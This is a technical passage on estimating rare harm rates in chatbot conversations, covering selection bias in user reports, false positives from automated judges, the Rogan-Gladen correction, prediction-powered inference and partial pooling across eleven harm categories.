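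Kawano, Li and Parker tested what happens when a biased sample is treated as random. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and chose which to continue with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then estimated average satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. They repeated this 100 times, for 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type.

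The estimates were too low, and larger samples didn't reduce the bias. They only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so coverage fell well below 95%. The selection was mild by one measure, since at the smallest sample size the correlation between a response's rating and whether it entered the sample was only about 0.03 in magnitude. Prediction-powered inference, which adds an AI judge's scores and corrects them with trusted labels, didn't solve the problem either, because those labels came from the same skewed sample. The judge's scores also captured little of the difference that drove the selection, with chosen and rejected responses about 5 points apart, compared with 28 in people's own ratings.

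The same is true of harm rates. Suppose harmful turns are twice as likely as harmless ones to enter a sample and nobody corrects for it. The estimated self-harm rate will then centre on 7.4 per 100,000 instead of the true 3.7. With 50,000 turns, the exact interval is wide enough to contain the true rate about 83% of the time. With 500,000 turns this falls to about 5%, and with 5 million to practically zero. Kawano and colleagues stress that the labelled data can't be used to tell whether an assumption about the selection is right.

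This defect is severe in user reports. Dobi and colleagues observe that people often don't report harmful content, especially content they were looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is probably worse for an assistant that helps with wrongdoing, because the user who received the help has a strong reason not to report it. Reports could also rise either because harm has increased or because the report button has become easier to find.

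Prompts that provoked bad answers in the past are also an unreliable guide to changes in harm rates. OpenAI keeps a set of such prompts from production, called Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues tested whether results on this set predicted whether real harm rates would rise or fall between successive models. Of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts gave the right direction in 7. Giving a uniform sample of past conversations to the new model and grading its replies gave the right direction in 12. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no unsafe answers from any of the models while the production rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6.

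Reports and flags are still useful because a confirmed case shows that a harm occurs and what it looks like, and can help train the risk scores that guide sampling. Confirmed cases also set a minimum for the rate. If users flag 2,000 of 10 million turns and reviewers who check them all confirm 100 as harmful, the rate is at least 1 per 100,000. To estimate the rest, the team has to sample the unflagged turns at random. If a sample of 50,000 contained one case, it would add 2 per 100,000, with an exact interval from 0.05 to 11.1. The total would then be about 3 per 100,000, with a plausible range from just above 1 to about 12.

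## How errors by automated judges distort low rates

The calculations so far assumed correct labels, but a language model supplies most labels because human review is slow and expensive. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, labelling by a model costs about 95% less than human review and covers more than a million items a day. Model judges miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. When harm is rare, the false flags distort the estimated rate far more than the misses do, because there are many more harmless turns to mislabel.

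### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let $r$ be the true rate of a harm, $q$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate. The judge's flags are the harmful turns it catches plus the harmless turns it flags by mistake, so the measured rate is

$$p = q\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Dobi and colleagues describe a policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% and a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of 100,000 items, 100 violate the policy. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge catches 90 of them, but it also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless items. The measured rate is therefore 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and about half of the flags are false. Yet the judge labels 99.89% of items correctly, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks.

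The same judge would be useless for self-harm in the eleven-category example. At a true rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns, it would flag about 103 turns in every 100,000, and only three of those flags would be correct.

Subtracting $r$ and dividing by it gives the relative error:

$$\frac{p-r}{r} = \frac{f}{r} - (1-q+f).$$

Missed cases lower the measured rate by at most the share of cases that the judge misses, but false positives raise it by a proportion of about $f/r$, which grows without limit as the harm gets rarer. The two errors cancel at a true rate $r$ of $f/(1-q+f)$. With a sensitivity $q$ of 90% and a false positive rate $f$ of 10 per 100,000, that point is almost exactly 100 per 100,000. The judge would therefore slightly understate the rate of sexual content, which is above that point, and overstate the rates of the other ten categories, which are below it.

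False positives also hide changes in low rates. The extremism rate rose from 0.9 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a fivefold increase. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 10 false positives per 100,000 would show a rise from 10.8 to 14.1, or 31%. With 100 false positives per 100,000, the rise would be 3%, which probably nobody would investigate.

A measured rate limits how high the judge's false positive rate can be, because false flags can't outnumber total flags. Williams and colleagues measured self-harm at 3.7 per 100,000 in about 700,000 conversations, which is roughly 26 flags. Even if all 26 were wrong, the false positive rate would be about 3.7 per 100,000, or at most 5.4 after allowing for chance. OpenAI's judge therefore has a far lower false positive rate on this category than the judge in Pinterest's illustration. Someone would have to read the replies to find out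 how many of the 26 flags are right.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If $q$ and $f$ are known, the equation for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\hat p-\hat f}{\hat q-\hat f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, whose raw scores researchers commonly publish without a correction or confidence interval. For a self-harm judge with 90% sensitivity and 10 false positives per 100,000, the measured rate is 13.3 per 100,000. Subtracting 10 and dividing by 0.9 gives back 3.7.

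In practice the team has to estimate $q$ and $f$ from turns with trusted labels, and those estimates have errors of their own. The delta method, which approximates how errors in the inputs of a formula affect its result, gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat p)+\hat r^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q)+(1-\hat r)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat q-\hat f)^2}.$$

For a rare harm, $\hat r^2$ is tiny and $(1-\hat r)^2$ is close to 1, so uncertainty about sensitivity barely affects the standard error of the corrected rate, while uncertainty about the false positive rate counts almost in full. If the judge has labelled enough traffic to make sampling error in $\hat p$ negligible, and the team has checked the judge on 50,000 harmless turns, the standard error of the corrected self-harm rate is about 5.0 per 100,000. If people had instead labelled 50,000 random turns for self-harm without the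 judge, the standard error would have been 2.7 per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of human labels. For a rare harm it reduces to approximately

$$f < q\,(2q-1)\,r.$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90%, its false positive rate must be below 72% of the true rate. For self-harm, that limit is about 2.7 per 100,000. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the general condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

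The corrected rate can also be negative. In 50,000 harmless turns, a judge with a false positive rate of 10 per 100,000 makes five false positives on average. If it makes seven, the team estimates $f$ at 14 per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate of 13.3, and the corrected self-harm rate is about −0.7 per 100,000. Seven or more false positives would occur in about 24% of such validation samples.

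The usual remedy for a negative estimate is to replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier wrongly flagged three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the study set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the measured share was below 3.2%. With so few errors, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. When a harm rate is set to zero this way, it means only that the judge's errors could explain all the flags, which is much weaker evidence than finding no harm. Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the average upward, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves overestimates unchanged.

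Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists found cases in which the corrected estimate has a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Self-harm would be such a case if the judge made only 1 false positive per 100,000 harmless turns. The raw rate would be about 4.3 per 100,000, which is too high by 0.6, while a correction based on 50,000 harmless turns would have a standard error of 1.6. Pinterest normally publishes the raw rate and applies the correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

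Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and Youden's $J$, which is $q-f$. $J$ works well for benchmarks where perhaps half the answers are right, but it barely reflects the small differences in false positive rate that matter for rare harms. With a sensitivity of 90%, $J$ is 0.89999 for a judge with 1 false positive per 100,000 and 0.899 for a judge with 100, yet only the first would be useful for measuring self-harm. The share of flags that are correct is a more informative number to publish, at 77% for the first judge and 3% for the second.

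### How many harmless turns a validation needs

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 1,000 harmless turns and it flags none of them. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as 300 per 100,000. The most common harm in the example, sexual content, has a rate of 110.2 per 100,000. This test therefore can't rule out that every flag in all eleven categories is a false positive.

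To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 per 100,000, the judge must make no mistakes on $m$ harmless turns, where

$$(1-0.00001)^m = 0.05,\qquad m \approx 299{,}600.$$

A single false positive raises the number of turns required from 299,600 to about 474,000. Even a judge that comfortably meets the standard may fail the test. If its true false positive rate is 0.5 per 100,000, it has a 22% chance of producing no false positives in 299,600 turns.

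Lee and colleagues' interval also has this problem. It adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label to the validation counts, which improves coverage at the accuracies typical of benchmarks. For a judge with no errors on 1,000 harmless turns, the adjusted false positive rate is about 100 per 100,000. If the judge's measured self-harm rate is 13.3 per 100,000, the interval runs from zero to roughly 120.

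The team can run the judge on 300,000 random turns and have people read only the turns it flags. Nearly every turn in a random sample of traffic is harmless, so the sample can stand in for 300,000 harmless turns, and each flag the readers reject is a false positive. A self-harm judge with 1 false positive per 100,000 turns would flag about 13 turns, which people could read in an afternoon or less.

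Sensitivity is harder to measure this way, because the missed cases are among the turns that nobody reads. Developers can test the judge on known harmful turns from red-teaming or user reports, but someone has already found those cases, and a judge that catches 90% of them may catch far fewer disguised requests. Lee and colleagues give a formula for dividing a validation budget between harmless and harmful turns. For the self-harm judge with 10 false positives per 100,000, the formula gives about 240 harmless turns for every harmful one. Dobi and colleagues also devote most of their validation budget to harmless items.

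The source of the validation turns matters as much as their number. Reviewers at Pinterest typically find that false positives are close to the policy line. A validation set full of borderline cases will therefore overstate the false positive rate in ordinary traffic, and a set of recipes and homework questions will understate it. Error rates can also differ between popular and obscure items. Pinterest draws its validation items from the same probability sample as the measurement and gives them the same weights, so that the error rates and the prevalence describe the same views.

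Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen partly because it works even when the share of positives in the validation set differs from the share in the traffic. However, the judge must have the same sensitivity and false positive rate on both. If those rates also held across models, a developer could validate a judge once and reuse the result for each new model.

Reusing a judge's error rates across models can produce large errors, as Fiedler's experiments show. He compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 33 points lower than Qwen's, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For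 rare harms, even a small change in the false positive rate can badly distort the estimate. If a new model's style raises that rate from 10 to 13 per 100,000 and the team still subtracts 10, the estimate for self-harm will be 7.0 per 100,000 instead of 3.7.

### A judge on all traffic, corrected by labels on a sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The judge labels all $N$ turns, people label a random subsample of $n$, and the estimate adds the average disagreement in the subsample to the judge's average:

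$$\hat r_{\text{PPI}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the judge's label, $y_i$ the trusted label and $S$ the subsample. If the judge flags too often, the second term is negative on average and removes the excess. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the subsample is random and the trusted labels are correct.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this formula is identical to one that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. They take a value known for everyone in a population, such as a prediction from census records, and correct it with a survey of a few people. This is useful because survey statistics already has theory about how to choose the subsample. Survey statisticians usually treat the population as fixed, while the PPI literature treats it as a sample from something larger,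 but the two approaches give practically the same intervals when $N$ is much bigger than $n$.

The variance of PPI depends on the disagreements. For a yes-or-no judge, each disagreement is $+1$ for a missed case and $-1$ for a false positive, so for a rare harm

$$\text{Var}(\hat r_{\text{PPI}}) \approx \frac{(1-q)\,r+f}{n}.$$

The direct estimate from the same labels has a variance of about $r/n$, so PPI is more precise only if $f<qr$. For self-harm, that means fewer than about 3.3 false positives per 100,000. With a worse judge, plain PPI gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone.

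The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat r_\lambda = \bar y_S + \lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\hat y_i\right).$$

The formula starts from the average of the trusted labels, $\bar y_S$, and adjusts it if the subsample contains unusually many or few flags. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as a control variate, a standard way to reduce chance error by using a related quantity whose average is known. The formula is plain PPI at $\lambda=1$ and ignores the judge at $\lambda=0$. Mozer equates it with the generalized regression estimator from survey statistics, where $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing trusted labels on judge labels. For a rare harm and a yes-or-no judge, Fiedler's expression for the best $\lambda$ simplifies to $qr/p$, the share of flags that are correct.

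The table shows what this means for self-harm, assuming a true rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns, 50,000 trusted labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity that has labelled a very large amount of traffic. The Rogan-Gladen column also assumes 50 known harmful turns for measuring sensitivity. All numbers in the table except the percentages are per 100,000 turns.

| False positive rate | Raw judge rate | Share of flags correct | Standard error, Rogan-Gladen | Standard error, PPI | Standard error, tuned PPI |
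|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 77% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 25% | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 103.3 | 3% | 15.7 | 14.2 | 2.7 |

The direct estimate has a standard error of 2.7 throughout. In theory, tuned PPI is never worse than that, because it gives a bad judge a weight near zero. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds it more efficient than Rogan-Gladen. But for self-harm, tuned PPI reduces the standard error only modestly unless the judge is extremely accurate. Even a judge with 10 false positives per 100,000 reduces it by only about 12%.

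All these methods assume that the trusted labels are correct, but people make false positives too. If a reviewer wrongly marks 10 harmless turns per 100,000 as self-harm, 50,000 labels will contain about five false cases and two real ones. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. Those test sets probably contain far more difficult items than ordinary traffic, so the size of the reduction doesn't carry over to it. Since a random sample yields only a handful of positives, several people can check each one with little extra work.

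### When the labelled sample contains no harm

A team has to estimate these standard errors from its own sample, and with few labels that can go badly wrong.

Suppose people label only 2,000 random turns and the self-harm judge makes 10 false positives per 100,000. In about 81% of such samples, the people and the judge agree on every turn. Plain PPI then makes no correction and returns the judge's raw rate of 13.3 per 100,000. Because the sample contains no disagreements, the standard formula also attributes no uncertainty to the correction, so the interval is very narrow and centred on the wrong rate. If the sample contains one false positive, the correction subtracts 1/2,000, or 50 per 100,000, and the estimate drops to about −37 per 100,000.

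Tuned PPI fails differently. When no labelled turns are harmful, the regression slope is zero, so the method ignores the judge and estimates a rate of zero. If the sample also contains no flags, the slope is undefined. An interval that treated the number of disagreements as a rare count would better reflect the uncertainty. By the rule of three, no disagreements in 2,000 turns is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 150 per 100,000.

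The team can do much better by labelling flagged and unflagged turns at different rates. Kawano and colleagues write PPI in a form that allows this, with each disagreement weighted by the inverse of its turn's chance of selection, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does the same for survey data. If people read every flag, the estimate becomes

$$\hat r = \frac{\text{confirmed flags}}{N}+\frac{N_0}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{missed cases found}}{n_0},$$

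where $N_0$ is the number of unflagged turns and $n_0$ is the number of those that people label.

In an example with 1 million turns and 37 cases of self-harm, the judge flags about 133 turns, of which 33 are harmful, and misses about four cases. People read all the flagged turns and 50,000 of the unflagged ones. They remove every false positive, so false positives no longer affect the estimate. The standard error is about 1.0 per 100,000, compared with 2.4 for tuned PPI on a uniform sample of about the same size.

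The number of missed cases remains uncertain. About 83% of the time, the unflagged sample contains none, and the estimate is 3.3 per 100,000. Otherwise it usually contains one, which represents 20 turns and raises the estimate to 5.3. If people labelled only 1,000 unflagged turns, a single missed case among them would add 100 per 100,000 to the estimate, the same kind of jump that a low-score case causes in risk-weighted sampling.

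A judge that gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers can reduce this problem if most of the cases it misses score just below the flagging threshold, because people can then label a larger share of the turns in that range.

### Learning a judge's errors from other tasks

When each category has few labels, the simplest way to use the labels from all of them is to apply one average correction everywhere, but this biases the estimate for any category where the judge's error differs from the average. Mozer shows a related problem in randomised experiments. If the judge's average error differs between the treatment and control groups, a shared correction leaves a bias equal to that difference, and more labels don't shrink it. For example, suppose the judge overstates the rate of violence by 20 per 100,000 and the rate of self-harm by 2. Subtracting the average of 11 from both would give 22.7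 for violence, where the true rate is 13.7, and −5.3 for self-harm.

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents GREPPI, a safer method for sharing information across tasks. It handles each task in three steps.

1. It takes the trusted labels from all the other tasks and fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected human scores. They use isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never goes down.
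2. It applies this curve to the judge's scores on the task of interest.
3. It runs PPI on the converted scores, using only the task's own trusted labels for the correction.

Because the last step uses the task's own labels, a bad curve makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A second method, AREPPI, blends the shared curve with one learned from the task itself, and gives more weight to whichever predicts the task's labels better. In simulations, AREPPI did better than GREPPI when the tasks differed greatly, but it needed more labels to become stable.

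Emmenegger and colleagues also prove a limit on what sharing can achieve. With the best possible $\lambda$, the variance of tuned PPI is

$$V^\star = \frac1n\left(1-\frac nN\right)S_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $S_Y^2$ is the variance of the trusted labels and $\rho$ is their correlation with the converted judge scores. Stretching or shifting the scores leaves the size of the correlation unchanged, so a straight-line conversion gains nothing over tuned PPI. A curve helps only if the true relationship between judge scores and human labels is curved.

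A harm judge that answers only yes or no produces two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so learning its errors from other categories can't beat ideally tuned PPI. To beat it this way, a developer needs graded scores from the judge, and those scores probably need to mean similar things across categories. However, the theorem assumes that the best $\lambda$ is known. A team with only one or two positives can hardly estimate $\lambda$, so borrowing a value from past data may still help in practice, even for a yes-or-no judge.

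Their main application is an audit of whether language models answer election questions differently depending on what users reveal about themselves. They took answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 186 questions about the 2024 US presidential election. Some prompts began with a statement of the user's race or party, such as "I am a Democrat." Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two of these prompt versions. For 40 pairs of answers per task, five people per pair rated how similar the meanings were, giving 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. GPT-5-mini was the automated judge and scored all the pairs.

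GREPPI gave the narrowest intervals, and AREPPI came closer to it as the number of labels grew. Nobody knows the true average human ratings for all 186 pairs, so Emmenegger and colleagues could not check coverage with the human ratings. They instead checked it in a version where GPT-5-mini's scores served as the truth and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. GREPPI again had the lowest errors and narrowest intervals, but with few labels the intervals from every tuned method contained the truth too rarely. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved coverage, so they also fixed it at 1 for the human ratings.

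That choice makes the election result harder to interpret. The theorem about straight lines applies only when $\lambda$ is tuned. At $\lambda=1$, rescaling the judge's scores can narrow the intervals, so part of GREPPI's advantage may come from rescaling. The similarity ratings were also spread between 0 and 1, so 40 of them carried much more information than 40 yes-or-no labels for self-harm would, since nearly all of those would be "no".

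Kawano and colleagues go further by smoothing the corrected estimates themselves across categories. This can reduce error even for a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, but it requires assumptions about how the true rates are related.

### Errors that all categories share

An average over many categories is usually more reliable than the estimate for any one category, because independent errors partly cancel. An error that the judge makes in every category, such as mistaking dark fiction for real intent, doesn't cancel. If it adds 5 false positives per 100,000 to each of the eleven categories, the average rate is also 5 per 100,000 too high, and the sum of the rates is 55 per 100,000 too high. Running the judge on ten times as much traffic doesn't reduce either error.

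If the errors in $K$ categories each have a typical size $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $\sigma=5$ and eleven independent errors, the average would typically be off by 1.5 per 100,000. With a correlation of 0.264, the mean halo found among AI judges of essays, it would typically be off by 2.9, and adding more categories could never bring the error below 2.6. A developer can estimate the correlation for a safety judge by checking its flags in several categories to see whether the same habits cause the mistakes.

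If the judge's false positive rate is the same for two models, it cancels when the team subtracts one measured rate from the other. In the earlier extremism example, the measured ratio was badly wrong, but the measured rate rose by 3.3 per 100,000, close to the true rise of 3.7. The errors no longer cancel if the new model writes in a way that causes more judging errors, or if the judge changes. On Pinterest's test set for one policy area, the sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change a published rate noticeably even if the traffic stayed the same.

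Agreement between two measurements by the same judge is no evidence that the judge is right. Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 graders for their pre-release forecasts and the later production traffic. The close match supports their method of simulating deployment, but graders that wrongly flagged dark fiction in both sets would also have produced a match.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the same policy area at Pinterest, a majority vote of three models matched the lowest false positive rate among them, which two of the models shared, and had higher sensitivity than either of those two. A vote can't remove a mistake that most of the models make, and models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Trusted labels in each category can reveal these shared mistakes, and for the rarest harms, labelling the flagged cases first takes the least effort.

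## Partial pooling: estimating all categories together

Even with correct labels, the eleven-category example has only one case of self-harm and none of mental health. Partial pooling uses all 152 cases in the sample to estimate each rate. In its simplest form, it barely changes the eleven estimates because the true rates differ so much.

### From two extremes to a compromise

Bob Carpenter's tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, starts from two extremes. With no pooling, the analyst estimates each category's rate from its own data alone, which gives the direct estimates. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes that all categories share one rate. For the eleven categories, this rate is 152/(11 × 50,000), or 27.6 per 100,000, which is more than seven times the true rate for self-harm and a quarter of the true rate for sexual content. The sum of squared errors over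 all categories is about 10,700 for complete pooling and 403 for the direct estimates.

Complete pooling would do very well if the true rates were nearly equal, because each estimate would then rest on 152 cases. A compromise gives a weight $w$ to the category's own data and the rest to the common mean:

$$\text{estimate} = w\times\text{direct estimate}+(1-w)\times\text{common mean}.$$

Let $V$ be the sampling variance of a direct estimate and $T$ the variance of the true rates around the common mean. For a category picked at random, and with the common mean known, the expected squared error is $w^2V+(1-w)^2T$. The first term is sampling noise, and the second is the bias from moving toward a mean that is wrong for this category. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

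$$w=\frac{T}{T+V}.$$

The shrinkage weight is $w$. If the true rates are all equal, $T$ is zero and the formula gives complete pooling. As $T$ grows, $w$ approaches 1 and the estimates approach the direct ones. A team can't observe $T$ but can estimate it, because real differences between categories make the direct estimates vary more than sampling alone would.

### The gamma-Poisson model

For a rare harm, the binomial count is almost exactly a Poisson count, which allows a simple model with two layers:

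$$K_c\mid r_c\sim\text{Poisson}(n\,r_c),\qquad r_c\sim\text{Gamma}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The first layer describes chance in the sampling. The second describes how true rates vary between categories, using a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has mean $\alpha/\beta$ and variance $\alpha/\beta^2$. After the team sees $K_c$ cases, Bayes' rule gives a Gamma$(\alpha+K_c,\ \beta+n)$ distribution for the rate. Its mean, the posterior mean, is

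$$\hat r_c=\frac{\alpha+K_c}{\beta+n}=w\,\frac{K_c}{n}+(1-w)\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+\beta}.$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier sample of $\beta$ turns with $\alpha$ cases in it. The Jeffreys estimate from the single-category calculations is the case $\alpha=\tfrac12$, $\beta=1$, which adds the same half a case for every harm. Partial pooling instead estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from all the categories together. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes when they estimate the two numbers first and then treat them as known.

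The simplest way to fit the model is to match its mean and variance to those of the counts. Under the model, the counts have mean $m=n\alpha/\beta$ and variance $s^2=m+m^2/\alpha$. The eleven counts have a mean of 13.82 and a sample variance of 244.96, so

$$\alpha=\frac{m^2}{s^2-m}=\frac{190.9}{231.1}\approx0.83,\qquad \beta=\frac{n\alpha}{m}\approx2{,}990,\qquad w=\frac{50{,}000}{52{,}990}\approx0.94.$$

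The earlier formula for the compromise gives the same weight. In counts, the average sampling variance $V$ is 13.8 and the estimated variance $T$ of the true values is 231.1, so the weight is $T/(T+V) = 231.1/244.9 \approx 0.94$.

Partial pooling raises the mental health estimate from 0 to 1.6 per 100,000 (0.83/52,990) and the self-harm estimate from 2 to 3.4, close to its true rate of 3.7. It lowers the high estimates, from 98 to 94.0 for sexual content and from 72 to 69.5 for harassment. None of the other seven estimates moves by more than 1.1.

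Pooling did slightly worse than the direct estimates in this sample, with a total squared error of 461 compared with 403. The difference comes from sexual content, where the direct estimate was already below the true rate of 110.2 and pooling lowered it further. Over many samples, with the fitted prior held fixed, the total squared error would average about 589 for the pooled estimates and 623 for the direct ones, so pooling would reduce it by roughly 5%.

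The gain is small because the rates that Williams and colleagues published differ thirtyfold, from 3.7 to 110.2 per 100,000. The fitted standard deviation between categories is about 30 per 100,000, four times the typical sampling error of about 7. The common mean is therefore a poor estimate for almost every category, and the best estimates give it little weight.

### Pooling on the log scale

The gamma-Poisson model gives every category the same weight, because all eleven have the same sample size. That seems wasteful for self-harm, whose one case says much less about its rate, in proportional terms, than the 49 cases of sexual content say about theirs. The logistic-normal model pools on a scale where proportions matter:

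$$K_c\mid r_c\sim\text{Binomial}(n,r_c),\qquad \log\frac{r_c}{1-r_c}\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

The quantity on the left of the second formula is the log-odds. For rates this low it is practically the logarithm of the rate, so the true rates follow a bell curve on a log scale. A direct estimate of the log rate has a sampling variance of about $1/K_c$, and the shrinkage weight becomes

$$w_c\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1/K_c}.$$

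With $\sigma=0.89$, the weight is about 0.97 for a category with 49 cases, 0.76 with four cases and 0.44 with one. The approximation is crude for very small counts and fails at zero, where the log of the direct estimate doesn't exist. The full model still gives an estimate there, computed numerically by averaging over all possible rates.

The last two columns of the table compare the models. All rates are per 100,000 turns. The log-scale prior has the same mean and variance as the fitted gamma prior, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the scale. Matching them makes $\sigma$ equal to 0.89 and the median rate 18.6.

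| Category | Cases | True rate | Direct estimate | Gamma-Poisson | Logistic-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 49 | 110.2 | 98 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Harassment | 36 | 63.4 | 72 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Hate | 17 | 39.0 | 34 | 33.6 | 32.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 19 | 32.1 | 38 | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 5 | 15.9 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Violence | 9 | 13.7 | 18 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| Sexual minors | 8 | 12.3 | 16 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
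| Non-violent wrongdoing | 4 | 11.4 | 8 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Mental health | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Extremism | 4 | 4.6 | 8 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 3.7 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

The two models nearly agree on the common categories and differ on the two with the smallest counts. The mental health estimate rises to 4.2 on the log scale, much closer to its true rate. The self-harm estimate ends up as far above the true rate as the direct estimate was below it. The extremism estimate gets worse under both models, because the direct estimate was already too high by chance and pooling raises it further. Across the seven rarest categories, the total squared error is 120 for the direct estimates, 105 for gamma-Poisson and 91 for logistic-normal.

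The estimate for mental health depends heavily on the prior's shape near zero. A gamma distribution with $\alpha$ below 1 concentrates probability there. The fitted gamma gives a category about a 6% chance of a true rate below 1 per 100,000, whereas the log-scale prior gives it about 0.05%. We can't tell which shape is right from eleven counts, only one of which is zero. The estimate also depends on the spread. With the same mean but a $\sigma$ of 1.1, the standard deviation of the logs of the published rates, it would be 3.0. A pooled rate for a category with no cases mostly reflects a modelling assumption, so a developer who publishes one should show the count beside it.

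### What the James-Stein result guarantees

Mathematicians knew by 1961 that pooling can beat direct estimates even when nobody has a model of how the true values vary. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the result and apply it to real data. Suppose there are $k$ independent estimates $X_1,\dots,X_k$, and each follows a normal distribution around its own true value $\theta_i$ with variance 1. The expected total squared error of these direct estimates is $k$. Now choose any initial guesses $\mu_i$ and compute

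$$\hat\theta_i=\mu_i+\left(1-\frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i-\mu_i),\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(X_i-\mu_i)^2.$$

With three or more quantities, this James-Stein estimator has an expected total squared error below $k$, whatever the true values are. If the guesses are exactly right, the expected total is 2. The formula is the same compromise as before. When the $X_i$ lie far from the guesses, $S$ is large and the estimates stay close to the $X_i$.

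Efron and Morris used 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They transformed the averages so that each had a variance close to 1, then pulled them toward the group's mean, giving each player's own record a weight of only 0.209. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the pooled estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. The players' averages over the rest of the season differed less than twofold, from 0.200 to 0.346, and chance has a large effect on 45 at-bats. Harm rates vary much more between categories relative to chance error, which is why each category's own data got a weight of 0.94.

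The guarantee covers only the expected total squared error, so pooling can make the estimate for an individual player worse. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter. He began at 0.400 and hit 0.346 afterwards. Pooling predicted 0.290, which was slightly further off than his early average. For an unusual member of the group, the expected squared error from pooling can be as large as about $k/4$ times that of the direct estimate.

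Their remedy for this is a "limited translation" estimator, which keeps the pooled estimate within a set distance of the direct one. One version cut the worst expected error for a single player from 4.60 times that of the direct estimate to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error. It put Clemente at 0.351. It did worse than full pooling for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and then hit 0.316, because it corrected less for his unlucky start.

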